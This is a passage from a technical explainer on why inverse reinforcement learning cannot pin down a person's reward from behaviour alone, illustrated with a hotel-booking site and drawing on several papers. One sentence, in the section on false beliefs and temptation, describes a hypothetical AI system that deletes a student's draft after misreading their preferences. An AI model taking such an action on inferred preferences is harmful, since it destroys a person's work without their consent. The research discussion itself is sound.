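Doubling both the reward and σ, the scale of the randomness in people's choices, leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. This is harmless when a designer is choosing between two sites for one kind of visitor, because doubling every reward doesn't change which site is better. It matters when the designer adds up rewards across groups. If 73 per cent of one group sort and 95 per cent of another do, the second group may care three times as much about the outcome, or its members may choose more consistently.

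A more obvious gap is the reward for pages that nobody can reach. If no link leads to a page of last-minute deals, any reward for that page fits the log. Skalse and colleagues point out that the estimate will then depend mostly on the algorithm's built-in tendencies. In practice, the reward for pages that visitors rarely open is nearly as poorly determined. A redesign that puts such a page on the front of the site therefore relies on the least reliable part of the estimated reward.

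Perfectly optimal visitors would reveal even less than soft-optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for optimal visitors, the rewards for rejected actions can fall short of the best action by any amount. A page that these visitors never open can have almost any reward, as long as the reward doesn't make going there attractive. Imperfect choices are more informative because people choose a worse option less often the worse it is, but this helps only if the analyst models the imperfections correctly.

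Letting the reward depend on what happens after an action adds another ambiguity. The mystery-deal button gives a reward of 5 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, for an average of −4. Rewards of 41 and −9 have the same average, so visitors would press the button equally often. If a redesign raised the chance of winning to one-half, the average would be 0 with the first pair of rewards and 16 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a redesign changes an action's transition probabilities, rewards of this kind can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give that action any average reward on the new site.

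Their result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. An analyst who uses r(s,a) formally avoids the result, but the reward for pressing the button then stays at −4 even when the odds improve.

### Fixing one reward in advance

An analyst can narrow the choice of rewards only by adding an assumption or collecting behaviour from another setting. Economists traditionally assume that the reward for one action, the anchor action, is known in every state.

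Suppose visitors can close the site from any page, and the analyst sets the reward for doing so to zero. Nothing follows, so Q is also zero for that action, and V(s) is simply −log π(close|s). If 5 per cent of visitors close the site from the sorted page, V is 3.0 there. Once V is known on every page, the formula above gives all the other rewards. The false 5 no longer fits, because it would charge visitors 5 for closing the site on the sorted page. Kang sets out the proof for anchors that don't end the session, where V solves

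V(s) = γE[V(s′)|anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

This equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

However, any error in the anchor causes errors in the other rewards. If people who give up on the sorted page are annoyed at wasting their time, the true reward for closing it might be −2. The analyst would then overestimate V on that page by 2 and underestimate the reward for pressing "sort" by 2.

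Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict what behaviour the model can represent. For the same reason, the site's logs can't be used to find out whether the assumed value is wrong. In Rust's bus-engine problem, the anchor is the action of replacing the engine, which has a price. A website owner has no comparable figure for what giving up and leaving is worth to a user.

### Rewards that depend only on the page

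Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The shaping term Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] must then be the same for every action in a state. If the result of each click is certain, Φ must be equal on all pages reachable from the same page. From the list, visitors can go to the sorted page or to the booked first offer, so Φ can't be −5 on one and 0 on the other. If these equalities link all the pages on the site, Φ is constant, and the reward is known up to an additive constant.

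Cao and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when outcomes are certain. The condition fails on a site where results pages lead only to hotel pages and hotel pages lead only back to results. The analyst could add c to every results page and subtract c/γ from every hotel page without changing anyone's behaviour. A link from one results page to another would remove the problem, because a visitor on a results page could then reach either kind of page.

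Under a state-only reward, two clicks on the same page can differ in value only through the pages they lead to. That is a serious limitation if the designer wants to know how much effort visitors will put up with. The designer can partly test the state-only assumption, though. With more than two actions per page, Cao and colleagues' equations outnumber the unknown values, so the observed choices may rule out every state-only reward.

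Adversarial IRL relies on this assumption to produce a reward that transfers. The function f in its discriminator takes the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs the shaping. Once the policy imitates the demonstrators perfectly, f equals log π(a|s). Kang proves that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, under four restrictions:

1. The true reward and g both depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, every shaped reward fits again.
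2. Every action has one certain outcome. With random outcomes, log π(a|s) depends on an average over possible next pages, while f uses the page that actually came up. A later variant replaces h(s′) with an estimated average, but it still needs transitions varied enough to rule out every Φ that isn't constant.
3. Overlaps of the kind just described join all the states, and every state can be both the start and the end of a step. Otherwise the constant can differ from one part of the site to another.
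4. Training reaches the exact solution. If it stops early, f reflects the unfinished contest between the policy and the discriminator.

The booking site violates the first restriction if clicking takes effort, and the second whenever a room sells out. A landing page that visitors reach only from a search engine violates the third. The fourth would be hard to verify because adversarial training has convergence problems.

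### Preferring the simplest reward

An analyst can also choose the simplest reward that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because Φ can be different at every step. One method looks for the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the session, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. The other assumes that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features, and looks for a solution with as few features as it can find.

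In a simulated 5-by-5 grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps, the first method found all five changes when given the exact policy. It found 1.1 on average with 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 with a million, and needed eight million to find all five. Because the method allows for sampling error, it infers fewer changes than actually occurred when data are scarce.

To test whether the second method's rewards transfer, Shehab and colleagues learned them from the exact policy in an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour in a grid with new barriers and in another with "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the true reward. A reward learned with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which assumed that preferences stayed constant, predicted behaviour in both new grids less well than reusing the old policy did.

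The true reward in that test did combine two features. Preferring simple rewards helps less on the booking site, where at least three are equally simple: 0.99 for having the cheaper room, 0.99 for pressing "sort", or −0.99 for taking the first offer. If the site opened with the list already sorted, visitors who chose the cheaper room would gain 0.99 under the first reward and nothing under the other two.

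### Patience and deadlines

A shaping term depends on the discount factor γ, so a false reward that fits patient people may not fit impatient ones. Suppose one group of visitors has γ = 0.9, and a false reward adds 5 for pressing "sort" and subtracts 5.56 on the sorted page that follows. For this group the two changes cancel, because 0.9 × 5.56 is about 5. For a group with γ = 0.5, the later loss counts for only 2.78, so the false reward makes sorting 2.22 more attractive than it really is, and the group's behaviour would not match it.

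Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed under two different discount factors can identify the reward up to a constant, if the available actions have varied enough effects. However, the analyst has to know both discount factors, and neither can be inferred from a single log. The two groups of users must also want the same things, but people in a hurry may well choose a different hotel for reasons other than how much they discount the future.

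A deadline can also help identify the reward. With one step left, a visitor's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the end state, while with two steps left it also depends on one later choice. The analyst can compare these choices to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show that a fixed deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same throughout and the analyst knows the value of the end state. On a site where a given link always leads to the same page, such a deadline identifies the reward if visitors can stay on the starting page, can reach every other page from it, and have one more step than the longest of those routes requires.

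A site that holds a room for ten minutes creates this kind of deadline. Most browsing has no deadline, and even with one, the analyst would need enough sessions to estimate people's choices separately for each amount of time remaining.

### Watching people on several versions of the site

Behaviour under a different T is the most direct evidence about a redesign. To separate m from c, the designer could show some visitors a layout in which sorting takes one extra click instead of two. If c is 0, 73 per cent will sort, as before. If c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, sorting is worth 1.5, and 82 per cent will sort.

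Telling these apart takes many visitors. If the truth lay between them, with 78 per cent of visitors sorting, the estimate of c would be about 0.27. With 100 visitors on each layout, the margin of error would be about 0.65 either way, so the designer still couldn't tell whether c was above zero. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4,200 visitors per layout.

A better-chosen layout would need far fewer visitors. If the page said that the first offer was already the cheapest, sorting would take two clicks and save no money. Half of visitors would sort if c, the penalty per click, were 0, and 27 per cent would if it were 0.5. About 400 visitors would be enough for the same margin. This assumes that the model still applies when there is no reason to sort, which might not be true of real visitors.

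The false 5 is even easier to detect. On a trial version where the sort button books the room directly, the false reward predicts that more than 99 per cent of visitors will press the button, when 73 per cent actually would. Testing ten visitors would probably be enough to reveal the error.

More generally, a wrong reward fits the behaviour in two environments only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough that the only shaping terms they share are constants. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition as a test on the transition probabilities and adds that the data can also come from one person in a changing environment, provided they adapt to the changes. Logs from before and after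 a past redesign could therefore help, if visitors wanted the same things throughout.

Even when the environments pass that test, a reward inferred from limited data can perform badly in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. In the first environment, actions do not affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect, which is enough to pass. People behave almost at random in both, so a reward with the sign reversed fits almost perfectly, but it performs badly in a new environment where actions matter. If each action led with certainty to a different state, a soft-optimal user would reach the better state 71 per cent of the time under the true reward and only 29 per cent under the reversed one.

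They propose using the angles between the environments' sets of shaping terms to measure how different the environments are, rather than only checking whether the environments pass. For a website, logs from two almost identical layouts are therefore little more useful than logs from one.

Villin and colleagues study which environments to observe. Their algorithm tries each environment once to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is still weak. In one experiment, simulated experts demonstrated a task in ten environments with 20 states and five actions each. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of reward, multiplied by 100. One column is for a set of ten training environments that differed from each other to a similar degree, and the other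 is for a set in which some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Rough estimate first, then chosen | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the gain in the first column came from using several environments rather than from selecting them carefully, though selection mattered more when the environments were uneven. The last two rows don't fit the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. When both methods learned from only one environment, copying the expert did better than inferring a reward and optimising it in another environment. The rewards in this experiment had little built-in structure to rule out false solutions, so a reward based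 on a few well-chosen features might have done better.

In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. Without the initial round of rough estimates, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking each maze in turn with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the open cells are all worth the same. The booking list with nothing to save is useful for a similar reason.

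Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such programme can achieve. The loss in a new environment has two parts, one of which shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but couldn't be inferred from behaviour in the observed ones, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. For example, if every version of the booking site charged visitors at the end, it might be impossible to infer from the logs how people feel about paying first.

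## When the model of how people choose is wrong

Many rewards fit the same log even when the analyst knows exactly how visitors choose. In practice, the analyst has to assume a behavioural model, the rule by which people's rewards produce their actions. The soft-optimal policy is one such rule, but real visitors also overlook buttons, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the analyst cannot separate the rule from the reward using behaviour alone.

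### A reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner covers everything about how a person decides, including skill, habits and biases. A planner and reward fit the behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy. In this set-up, the analyst already knows π and the transition function perfectly, so more sessions would not help.

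Every reward function then fits every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. For example, three very different pairs explain a visitor who always sorts:

- **Rational:** the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for sorting and 0 for everything else.
- **Anti-rational:** the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for sorting and 0 for everything else.
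- **Indifferent:** the planner sorts whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.

All three pairs predict every click correctly, but they imply different designs. If the rational pair is right, the best site is the one where people press "sort" as often as possible, even if a better site would make sorting unnecessary. If the anti-rational pair is right, it is better to hide the button, and if the indifferent pair is right, there is no reason to prefer any design.

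The 73-to-27 split has the same problem because it fits different reward gaps under different assumptions about how people choose. In the soft-optimal model, 0.99 is the rationality coefficient β multiplied by the gap in reward. If β is 1, the gap is 0.99. If β is −1, meaning that people favour worse options, the gap is −0.99. If the planner is indifferent and 73 per cent of visitors sort out of habit as a baseline policy, the gap is zero.

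Watching people on several versions of the site can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it may not help here, because a planner can ignore or reverse the reward on every version. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy. Whatever policy a system follows for a person, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret. This is a worst case over all rewards between −1 and 1, so a designer can't use it to estimate the likely loss.

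### Why simplicity does not select the sensible pair

The three pairs look contrived, so an analyst might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
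2. A few instructions are enough to build each of the three contrived pairs from the policy. For the rational pair, they are "give 1 to whatever action the policy takes" and "take the action with the highest reward".
3. The contrived pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. A sensible pair, which matches our judgements about when people act irrationally, contains a lot of further information and is more complex.

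The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly, but the fourth is a conjecture. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of that effect for each product. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

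A preference for simplicity would barely distinguish the contrived pairs from the sensible one, even if the shortest description of a person's policy involves their real goals and habits. It may well involve them, since a policy for every situation a person might face is enormously complicated, but the contrived pairs would still need only a few more instructions. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a visitor who likes saving money from one who hates it and always fails to avoid it, because reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the length of the program. This second conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture.

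Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures of these pairs that use different ones in different situations.

### Assumptions and other evidence

The theorem applies to an analyst who relies only on observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Ordinary IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as acting sensibly and the analyst cannot derive it from observations. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. Even weak assumptions can help. Assuming only that visitors get more of what they want than they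 would by clicking at random rules out the anti-rational pair.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell them apart, as long as they knew what each part of it referred to. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

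Even that assumes Alice is trying to get what she wants. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so a designer who believes the answers is assuming that visitors are sincere. This is far more plausible than assuming that they are anti-rational, but the designer can't establish it from the log.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how a person plans. In all their methods, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one method, they also assumed that the analyst knows the person's reward in some tasks. They trained a neural network to predict the person's behaviour in those tasks, then used it to infer the reward in the others.

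Another method works without known rewards but assumes people are close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's actual behaviour.

The researchers tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The demonstrators included an overconfident one, which underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, and a "naive" one, which set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. Half of the 12 also made random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the method with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

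| Demonstrator | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from an optimal start | Network that assumes optimal choice | Network that assumes noisy choice | Exact planner that assumes optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive | 91.1 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 96.1 |
| Random errors only | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 8.7 |
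| Naive, with random errors | 98.5 | 75.8 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network is much larger than this benefit, since an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent with the optimal demonstrator. That comparison holds only for demonstrators who make no random errors. When they did, the exact planner's assumption of optimal choice often failed badly, and learning the planner was much safer.

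Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the network and rewards together without starting from optimal behaviour. The resulting rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet when they moved the walls, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from optimal behaviour. The learned planner and reward predicted behaviour well together, although the reward was useless by itself. If an analyst learns the planner and the reward from the same data, accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that the reward is right, even on a changed site.

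The booking site could create tasks with known rewards by paying people to find the cheapest room. If only 80 per cent used the sort button, the designer would know that some had missed or misunderstood it. But paid testers may search more carefully than ordinary visitors, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

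No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. If so, better psychological models will steadily improve IRL; otherwise, misspecification may be an insurmountable problem in practice.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that an analyst has unlimited data but assumes the wrong behavioural model. They test whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. They also apply a harder test, which is whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

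A model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no errors on either test. The Boltzmann-rational model does better. It assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of the action if they choose optimally from then on. It correctly identifies the best policies as long as, on every page, people take the best action more often than any other and take every action at least occasionally, even if they are careful on one page and careless on the next. The soft-optimal model differs slightly in assuming that people allow for their own future imperfections.

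Both the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models must be right about everything except the overall level of randomness to rank every policy correctly. Villin and colleagues note that a wrong level only rescales the reward, which does not change the ranking.

A wrong discount factor or transition function fails both tests. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error in either is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies. In 2022, they had thought it probably would.

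The error in an inferred reward can be measured as its distance from the true reward, ignoring harmless differences such as potential shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are opposite. A distance of 0.5 can be considered very large, because the two rewards then have little to do with each other. If the analyst's discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, the standard models of how people choose cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

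A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose visitors' true discount factor is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.89 and infers a reward of 500.99 for pressing "sort", followed by a penalty of 561.80 on the sorted page. Discounted at 0.89 to the moment of pressing "sort", the penalty is 500, so the total for sorting is 0.99, which fits the log perfectly. At 0.90, the discounted penalty is 505.62 and the total is −4.63, which would mean that visitors dislike sorting.

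The example depends on huge rewards that almost cancel. With 5 in place of 500, the same error in the discount factor would change the total by only 0.06. An analyst can avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards, and Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the possible rewards. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward. It would be reasonable to assume that no user values a click at 500, but harder to justify assuming that clicks have no value at all.

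Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a good reward if the policy is slightly wrong. If 51 per cent of visitors sort, the inferred reward gap is 0.04, and if 49 per cent do, it is −0.04, so a small change in the policy reverses the ranking of the options. This would matter little on the present site because visitors barely care which option they get. It could matter more on a new site where the designer relies on the sign of that preference.

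### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first present a worst case. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they prove that an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to an error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards.

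The proof constructs a person who is biased towards exactly the actions in the dataset and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. Each bias covers only a tiny range of actions, so the model stays close to the person's actual behavior on average. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases that match the recorded actions so precisely.

They then prove a bound on the error under two conditions. The first is that the data would identify a single reward if the analyst knew the right model. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward weights change. With θ* for the true weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones, the bound is

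E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)].

The average on the right is over the pages people actually visit. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the behavioural model should improve the inferred reward.

Strong log-concavity excludes cases where raising a reward makes an action first less attractive, then more. Hong and colleagues give an example in a 3-by-3 grid, where going up from the centre is best if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that real data rarely identify a single reward function. They also object to measuring error by the distance between weights, since two reward functions can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

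The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × Rmax × |error in γ| / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)),

where Rmax is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to about 3.6. For comparison, a model that predicts that 91 per cent of visitors will sort when only 73 per cent do has a divergence of 0.14.

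In their experiments, the errors were smaller than this worst case. In three simulated grids, the demonstrator chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with moves going astray 30 per cent of the time. The researchers gradually biased the demonstrator to either underestimate the chance of a slip or care too little about the future. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily with the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, both with a demonstrator that misjudged the engines and with one that had not finished learning the game.

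The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed near-optimal play would misjudge where the players were trying to land. As the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in more of the imitation model, the error in the inferred landing site fell.

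These results are encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so the inferred reward couldn't contain the large cancelling rewards that cause trouble in Skalse and Abate's results. Mixing in the players' own policy also ensured that the model moved closer to how they actually chose, but a designer who replaces one theory of human bias with another can't be sure of that.

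Villin and colleagues offer a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a single reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment, the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the people themselves do, apart from sampling error. The guarantee fails if the mistake depends on the page layout, as when visitors overlook a button.

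### Options the visitor never saw

Suppose that only 80 of the 100 visitors to the booking site noticed the sort button. All 73 who sorted must have noticed it, so only 7 people saw the button and decided against using it. The other 20 took the first offer without knowing that they had a choice. The gap among those who noticed is

log(73/7) ≈ 2.3,

compared with 0.99 when the analyst assumes that everyone saw both options. The standard model has interpreted 20 oversights as evidence that sorting isn't worth much.

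If the designer makes the button impossible to miss and the other 20 want the same things as the 80, about 91 per cent of visitors will sort. A model based on 0.99 predicts 73 per cent, because it assumes that everyone already sees the button. The designer might therefore decide that a clearer button would be pointless.

The mistake can even reverse the inferred preference. If only 40 visitors noticed the button and 36 of them sorted, the gap among those who noticed would be log(36/4), or 2.2. The standard model would give log(36/64), or −0.58, which implies that visitors dislike sorting. Most people here do not take the best action, so Skalse and Abate's guarantee for the Boltzmann-rational model does not apply.

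Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't cover inattentive visitors either. If 20 per cent of visitors never see the button, the probability of taking the first offer can't fall below 20 per cent, however valuable sorting becomes. The logarithm of that probability therefore levels off, but the bound assumes strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm to fall faster and faster. With these numbers, the condition fails once sorting is worth more than about 0.8.

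Collecting more sessions would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. In this example, the inferred gap would converge to 0.99, while the true gap was 2.3.

The log doesn't show how many people noticed the button. If 74 did, the gap would be log(73/1), or 4.3, but if only 73 did, there would be no finite estimate. The site could record whether the button was on the screen, though people could still overlook it. An experiment that highlights the button for some visitors would be better evidence, as long as the highlighting doesn't also persuade them that they ought to sort.

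*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in general. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger packet with dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

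One study simulated a person and a robot in four grids, giving the person one random set of routes to choose from and having the robot assume another. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's beliefs often changed too little to affect its plan. The largest losses occurred when the person lacked the best route and also had routes missing from the set the robot assumed. These losses could be ten times as large as the maximum when only one of these conditions was true.

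The booking site shows why this combination is so harmful. Suppose a visitor overlooks the sort button, compares the first offer with a more expensive room advertised in an email, and takes the first offer because it is cheaper. An analyst who knows about the sort button but not the email thinks the visitor passed up a cheaper room that sorting would have shown, and infers that the visitor prefers expensive rooms. Including the emailed room in the model would have corrected this inference.

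Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average when the person would choose the same option from either set and the robot is as likely to include too many options as too few. Each harmful mistake then has an equally likely helpful counterpart. The result doesn't apply to the 20 inattentive visitors if seeing the button would have changed what they did.

In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal", as someone might if they took the word literally. The best route avoided all the lava but never reached the goal. Because the person didn't consider that route, they demonstrated a long one that crossed some lava. The robot treated the safer route as one the person had rejected, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

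The opposite problem arises when a sensible choice looks like a mistake because the log omits something the visitor knew, such as a friend's warning about the cheaper hotel. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make people's actions appear optimal. One intended setting is healthcare, where a doctor may have seen something that nobody entered in the patient's record. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation but not a proven one, because a real mistake could also look sensible after a small change to the record.

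### False beliefs and temptation

An analyst who knows which mistakes people tend to make can include them in the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) include false beliefs and plans that people later abandon. They mention a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day, a case where a model can predict the smoking accurately and still be wrong about what the person values.

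Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by weighting a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. A month in advance, $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. A constant discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because it always gives the same relative weight to two rewards a day apart.

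Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't expect to change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. In their example, both kinds prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. The naive person takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past the doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An ordinary model would treat the naive person's route as random error, or infer that they prefer doughnuts.

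Their algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and calculates how probable each one is, given the observed routes. The sophisticated person's detour passes a closed noodle shop, so another possible explanation is that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations until further evidence favours one.

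In one test, an imaginary person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because one of the routes looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The comparison tests only whether the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do, because the imaginary person had no true preference to check.

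An analyst who models the wrong bias can do more harm than one who models none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An analyst who assumes instead that the student gives in to short-term pleasures would infer that the student enjoys the late nights of writing. Shah and colleagues give the exaggerated example of an AI system that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

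On the booking site, visitors who take the first offer when a countdown timer appears may be giving in to pressure, or they may believe the room is about to sell out. A designer who wants to help would remove the timer in the first case and check that it was accurate in the second. The log would look the same in both cases, but the designer could compare visitors who had seen a reliable count of the remaining rooms with visitors who hadn't.

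Most models of bias also assume that it stays constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people treats their policy as fixed. A visitor who missed the sort button on Monday may find it on Tuesday, and an analyst who combines the two sessions could mistake the new behavior for a change in what the visitor wants.

### When mistakes reveal more

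In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that some biases make a person's reward easier to infer than if the person were rational, provided that the analyst models the biases correctly. In one of their examples, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk, which reveals their preference.

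The mystery-deal button, which wins a prize one time in ten and otherwise loses the visitor 5 units, works the same way. Among soft-optimal visitors who know the odds, 1.8 per cent press it if the prize is worth 5, and 2.9 per cent if it is worth 10. An analyst would need a lot of data to tell the two prize values apart.

Now suppose visitors wrongly believe that the button wins half the time. Pressing it then seems to them to be worth 0 with a prize of 5 and 2.5 with a prize of 10, so the share who press it rises from 50 to 92 per cent. The false belief makes visitors worse off but gives the analyst much better evidence, because even a small sample would be enough to tell which prize they were playing for.

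This works only if the analyst knows about the belief. If half of visitors press the button, an analyst who assumes they know the true odds will infer that the average result is worth 0 to them. The prize would then have to be worth 45, nine times its true value of 5. The designer might conclude that visitors love gambling and build a site with more mystery deals.

Uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, even when people judge it correctly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds this for single yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs two kinds of mistake. Nearly everyone makes the same choice about an obviously good or bad hotel, but choices about a doubtful one show how much risk people will accept. Someone who books only when the hotel has at least an 80 per cent chance of being good treats booking a bad hotel as four times as bad as missing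 a good one. The paper also shows that uncertain decisions can identify a person's exact preferences even if the person doesn't choose optimally.

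## Users who differ, change or react to the system

ISO, like most IRL methods, assumes that one fixed reward function produced the whole log. But a booking site serves business travellers, families and people who are only browsing, and any of them may want something different next year. The site may also change what they want, and they may click differently because they know it records their clicks.

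### When the average visitor does not exist

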